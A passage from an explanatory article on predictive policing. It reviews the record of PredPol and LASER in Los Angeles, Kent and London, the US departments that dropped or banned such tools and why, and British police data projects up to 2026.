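| More than 1 hour | 195 | 1% |

A car can cross a box in under 30 seconds, so more than half of these visits were probably officers driving through. Some officers may have chosen that route on purpose, and others may have been going somewhere else. The few visits longer than ten minutes made up at least 49% of the recorded time, and some of those weren't patrols. The box with the most visits, 458 in the month, contained a police building. Two boxes with police buildings accounted for 30% of the visits that lasted more than an hour.

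Cars spent 1,294 hours in the boxes that month, or about two hours a day in each police area. In the randomised trial of 2011 to 2013, officers logged more than ten hours a day in the software's boxes in each division. The real gap is probably smaller, because logged time is too high when officers forget to log out. Even if the trial's doubtful estimate of one fewer crime per 1,000 minutes in the boxes were right, two hours a day would prevent only about one crime every eight or nine days in each area.

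The inspector general thought PredPol's effect on residents was probably limited, despite complaints that it brought heavy policing to some neighbourhoods. Visits were mostly short, two-thirds of the boxes had ten or fewer in the month, and those visited most often were mainly in commercial areas. However, a few places got long or frequent visits, and the department had no data linking the boxes to the stops and arrests officers made there.

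### LASER's zones and lists

LASER began in the Newton area in 2011, and 16 of the 21 areas had adopted it by 2018. It involved little forecasting, although newspapers often called it predictive policing. An analyst looked at a heat map of past gun crime, drew a zone around the densest part, and kept it for at least nine months, which is ordinary hot spots policing. The other half of the programme was a list of people. Analysts gave people points for gang membership, being on parole or probation, recent arrests for violence and incidents involving a gun, plus one point for each "quality police contact". They labelled the 12 highest scorers in each area "chronic offenders".

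Police cars spent 138,498 hours in the LASER zones in 2018, but 51% of that time came from parked cars with nobody in them. The department counted these because it believed an empty police car can also deter crime. Three areas had a zone with a police building inside it, and cars parked there may have accounted for up to a third of the city's total. The remaining time came to 4.6 hours a day per zone. Officers answering calls accounted for 39% of that, and they would have come anyway. Activity that officers started themselves, such as stops and extra patrol, took about 30 minutes a day per zone.

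Violent crime fell by 5% in the zones between 2017 and 2018 and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than the surrounding streets in seven areas and the same or worse in six. More patrol time did not reliably coincide with less violent crime. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2% lower. In the last quarter, patrol time was 17% lower and violent crime was 9% lower.

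The best earlier evidence for LASER came from Newton, where homicides fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The drop was too large to put down to chance alone, and researchers found no similar fall in violent crime in 18 other areas. But Justice & Security Strategies, the research firm that reported these results, had helped to design LASER and received $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 spent on the programme. The inspector general knew of no study of the 15 other areas that had adopted it.

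The list had worse problems. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points at all. Among those with an itemised score, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime on record. Five of the eight areas that the inspector general visited accepted informal referrals from officers, and two ignored the points. The programme was still far less intrusive than the one in Pasco County. Nearly 30% of the people had no follow-up on record, and when officers tried to check on or contact someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time.

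### Why the review could not judge the effect on crime

The inspector general did not conclude whether either programme had reduced crime, because the patrol records were unreliable and too many other things affect crime. The department's dashboard, which relied on officers' codes, showed time in PredPol's boxes rising by 41% from 2017 to 2018 and vehicle crime falling by 3%. The inspector general didn't analyse the relationship further because the two sets of patrol records differed so much.

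Better records would have been of limited help in evaluating PredPol, because the software was available in every area and the city had no comparison group. Patrol hours would still have depended partly on how busy officers were, a problem that also affected the trial's regression. The inspector general recommended that the police seek independent evaluations of each programme.

### How both Los Angeles programmes ended

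The Los Angeles Police Department stopped issuing the chronic offender lists in August 2018, but the public didn't learn of this until the following March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The department ended the rest of LASER in April 2019. A spokesman called the data "inconsistent", although Chief Michel Moore had just argued that such programmes had helped bring the lowest crime rates in years. Moore's memo to the commission, as MyNewsLA reported, also proposed looking for "micro" hot spots of about 500 by 500 feet, which is the size of a PredPol box.

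The department used PredPol for a year longer. In October 2019 it promised a manual, regular public reports and a unit to oversee its data programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will occur* (2019). Officers would also stop logging their time in the boxes. Their logs were the less reliable of the two records, but without them there was nothing to check the other against. The commission approved the changes 3–0. One commissioner had left the discussion because a non-profit she ran had accepted $7,500 from PredPol in 2014, when the company was trying to expand in the department.

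An assistant chief expected to measure results in early 2020, but a memo on 15 April 2020 ended the use of PredPol immediately. BuzzFeed News reported that Moore blamed the city's finances during the pandemic, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, which had campaigned against the software for years, credited its own organising. Moore's explanation is plausible. The company was supplying the software free at the time of the review, but The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020) quotes Moore on cost projections of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The two explanations are compatible, because a programme is easier to cut after years of criticism and without any measured benefit to justify the cost.

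### Kent's five years with PredPol

Kent Police paid about £100,000 a year for PredPol and let the contract lapse in March 2018, according to KentOnline. Accounts of the starting date vary, but the force tried the software in one division over the winter of 2012 to 2013 and then used it across the county. Street violence fell 6% during the four-month pilot, which could easily be chance in a single division. Crime then rose in the first full year. The force attributed the rise to officers not knowing how to use the software, though nobody applied that explanation to the pilot's result.

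The BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software* reported the force's view that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crime was likely. Superintendent John Phillips said that showing a reduction in crime was "more challenging". Both statements are consistent with the silent tests, in which the software beat Kent's analyst but predicted too few crimes for patrols to make a visible difference to the county's figures.

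Phillips said the force stopped using the software because of a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses. The force also reviewed the system's cost and effectiveness. The local head of the Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, had found the software useful but said officers had less and less time for it as crime rose and budgets shrank. PredPol's chief executive called Kent a "customer on pause".

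The licence probably cost less than the officers' time on patrol. Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, calculated from 21,372 records that Kent patrols spent an average of 30 minutes in a box during each 12-hour period. If each record covers one box for one period, patrols totalled about 10,700 hours in six months, and the licence cost around £5 per hour of patrol, well below an officer's pay. Patrol time varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 minutes, so many boxes must have had only a few minutes of patrol while others had an hour or more.

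### London's comparison of four products

The same evaluation dealt mainly with London's Metropolitan Police, which tried three commercial products from 2013, each in two boroughs, and used its own model in the other 26. The force's model gave a weight of 3 to crimes one week old, 2 to those two weeks old and 1 to those three weeks old. It spread each crime's weight over nearby squares and flagged the ten highest-scoring 250-metre squares in each borough.

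Bryant and colleagues compared all four products by having them forecast four kinds of theft, robbery and burglary for each shift in Reading and Slough, two towns outside London, from January to April 2015. Each product could flag about 0.31 square kilometres per town. Hit rates ranged from 8.7 to 17.7% in Reading and from 4.0 to 10.1% in Slough, and no product was consistently better in both towns. The models did best in Reading mostly by flagging its shopping district, where pickpockets work.

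That seems to favour the free model, but non-disclosure agreements with the vendors required the published version to label the products A to D, so readers can't tell whether the London police's own spreadsheet-like method performed as well as the commercial ones.

Officers used the software inconsistently, with one product used at about 16% of the possible level. In a survey of about 100 officers and staff, only 23% used the maps every shift and 52% used them sporadically or never. Officers patrolled predicted areas more often and for longer when they already regarded those areas as hot spots, which fits the Dutch finding that people trust advice they agree with. A separate analysis of three boroughs found a slight fall in crime that was not statistically significant. Bryant and colleagues advised the police to work out whether any gain in accuracy justified the price, and to run their own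 randomised trials instead of relying on vendors' results.

### Smaller departments and their reasons

About 50 American police departments have used PredPol, according to Techwire. *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, lists nine places that ended or banned such tools. The list can't show how common each reason was, because it comes from a critic of the tools and most departments never explained their decisions publicly.

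| Place | What happened | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|
| Rio Rancho, New Mexico | Ended its PredPol contract | Told the department nothing it didn't know |
| Milpitas, California | Left a three-year, $37,000 contract after one year | Minimal benefit for the cost |
| Mountain View, California | Stopped in 2018 after five years and over $60,000 | Mixed results |
| Palo Alto, California | Stopped after three years | Not effective |
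| Hagerstown, Maryland | Cancelled a $15,000-a-year service in 2018 | Skewed data and little effect |
| Pittsburgh | Suspended its programme in June 2020 | Concern about racial bias |

None of the departments that called the software ineffective had results from a controlled trial. Their judgements mostly reflect whether officers found the maps surprising or useful. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police told The Markup that his department dropped PredPol because it had hardly used the software.

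A study commissioned by the Hagerstown police department found that crimes reported at the police station had distorted the forecasts, presumably because the records gave the station's address. In Los Angeles, police buildings distorted the patrol figures. Both errors can be found in an afternoon with a map, but they were present in systems already in use.

Pittsburgh's decision is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence on crime. Its trial had produced one of the more credible results in the field. Serious violence was lower in patrolled cells, and there were very few arrests. The city still suspended the programme during the protests of 2020, and now bars its public safety department from using predictive policing technology. Residents can object to the practice on principle, or distrust the records behind it, whatever a trial shows about crime and arrests.

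Santa Cruz, which had given PredPol much of its early publicity, put a moratorium on predictive policing in 2017 and banned it by ordinance in 2020. New Orleans and Oakland followed within months. Oakland's police had already turned PredPol down in 2015. Birch, an official who had asked the mayor for the money, told Motherboard that the software might have reduced crime further, but that the risk of more disproportionate stops of Black and Hispanic residents was "just not worth it".

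Favourable verdicts tend to date from the early years. Route Fifty (2015) reported that Atlanta's police were pleased with a 90-day pilot in two of their six zones, and that Norcross, a small city nearby, had seen a 20% fall in the crimes that PredPol forecast. The Atlanta comparison was with the previous year, so it cannot separate the software's effect from other causes of changes in crime.

Police in at least one German state kept their forecasts, though that doesn't show the forecasts reduce burglary. The 2024 study that followed forecasts from a state criminal police office to local stations described a system in regular use, well after most of the American programmes had ended. Forecasts may be easier to keep when a central unit produces them, since a local station doesn't have to justify a licence fee every year.

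### What became of the products

ShotSpotter, which sells sensors that detect gunfire, bought HunchLab in 2018 and added it to its product range. PredPol became Geolitica in 2021 and has since closed. Larger technology companies, including IBM, Microsoft and Palantir, had also developed their own tools (The Markup, 2020).

Combining products makes forecasts harder to evaluate, as in Chicago's support centres, and obscures their cost. Los Angeles paid an estimated $1.8 million a year for the Palantir applications that displayed LASER's zones and patrol times, but those applications had many other uses, and the inspector general couldn't say how much of the spending was for LASER or PredPol.

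### Forecasting and data analysis in 2026

Palantir's role in Los Angeles shows how loosely people use the word "predictive". Its platform let officers search arrest records, interview cards and crime reports together, and it tracked time spent in the zones. Neither task involves a forecast. A heat map of last year's shootings is only an implicit forecast. PredPol's daily list of boxes is an explicit one, because anyone can check it afterwards against the crimes of that shift.

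Much of what British police are now building is for searching data. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) describes a large increase in data sharing between forces, and tools under development with Palantir that will let investigators use AI to analyse data from mobile phones. Such tools could help solve past crimes, and a fair test would count solved cases and wrongful suspicions. PredPol's accuracy in predicting where crime will happen does not show how well these tools will work.

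In August 2025 the British government also announced plans for a national crime map of England and Wales, meant to help police see where crime is likely. That is much closer to place-based forecasting. The obvious comparison is with the maps of known hot spots that forces already use. Since 2021 the Home Office, the interior ministry, has paid for extra patrols and longer-term problem-solving in places with serious violence, first in 18 forces and then in 20. In March 2025 it published an evaluation, *Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023*, though the ministry was reporting on a programme it had paid for.

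The European Union's AI Act still allows police to use place-based forecasts, so the law won't decide their future there. The United States has no comparable national rule, only bans in some cities. The British map and the Palantir tools are unfinished, so neither has field results. If a few forces get the map before the rest, choosing them at random would let the others serve as a control group.
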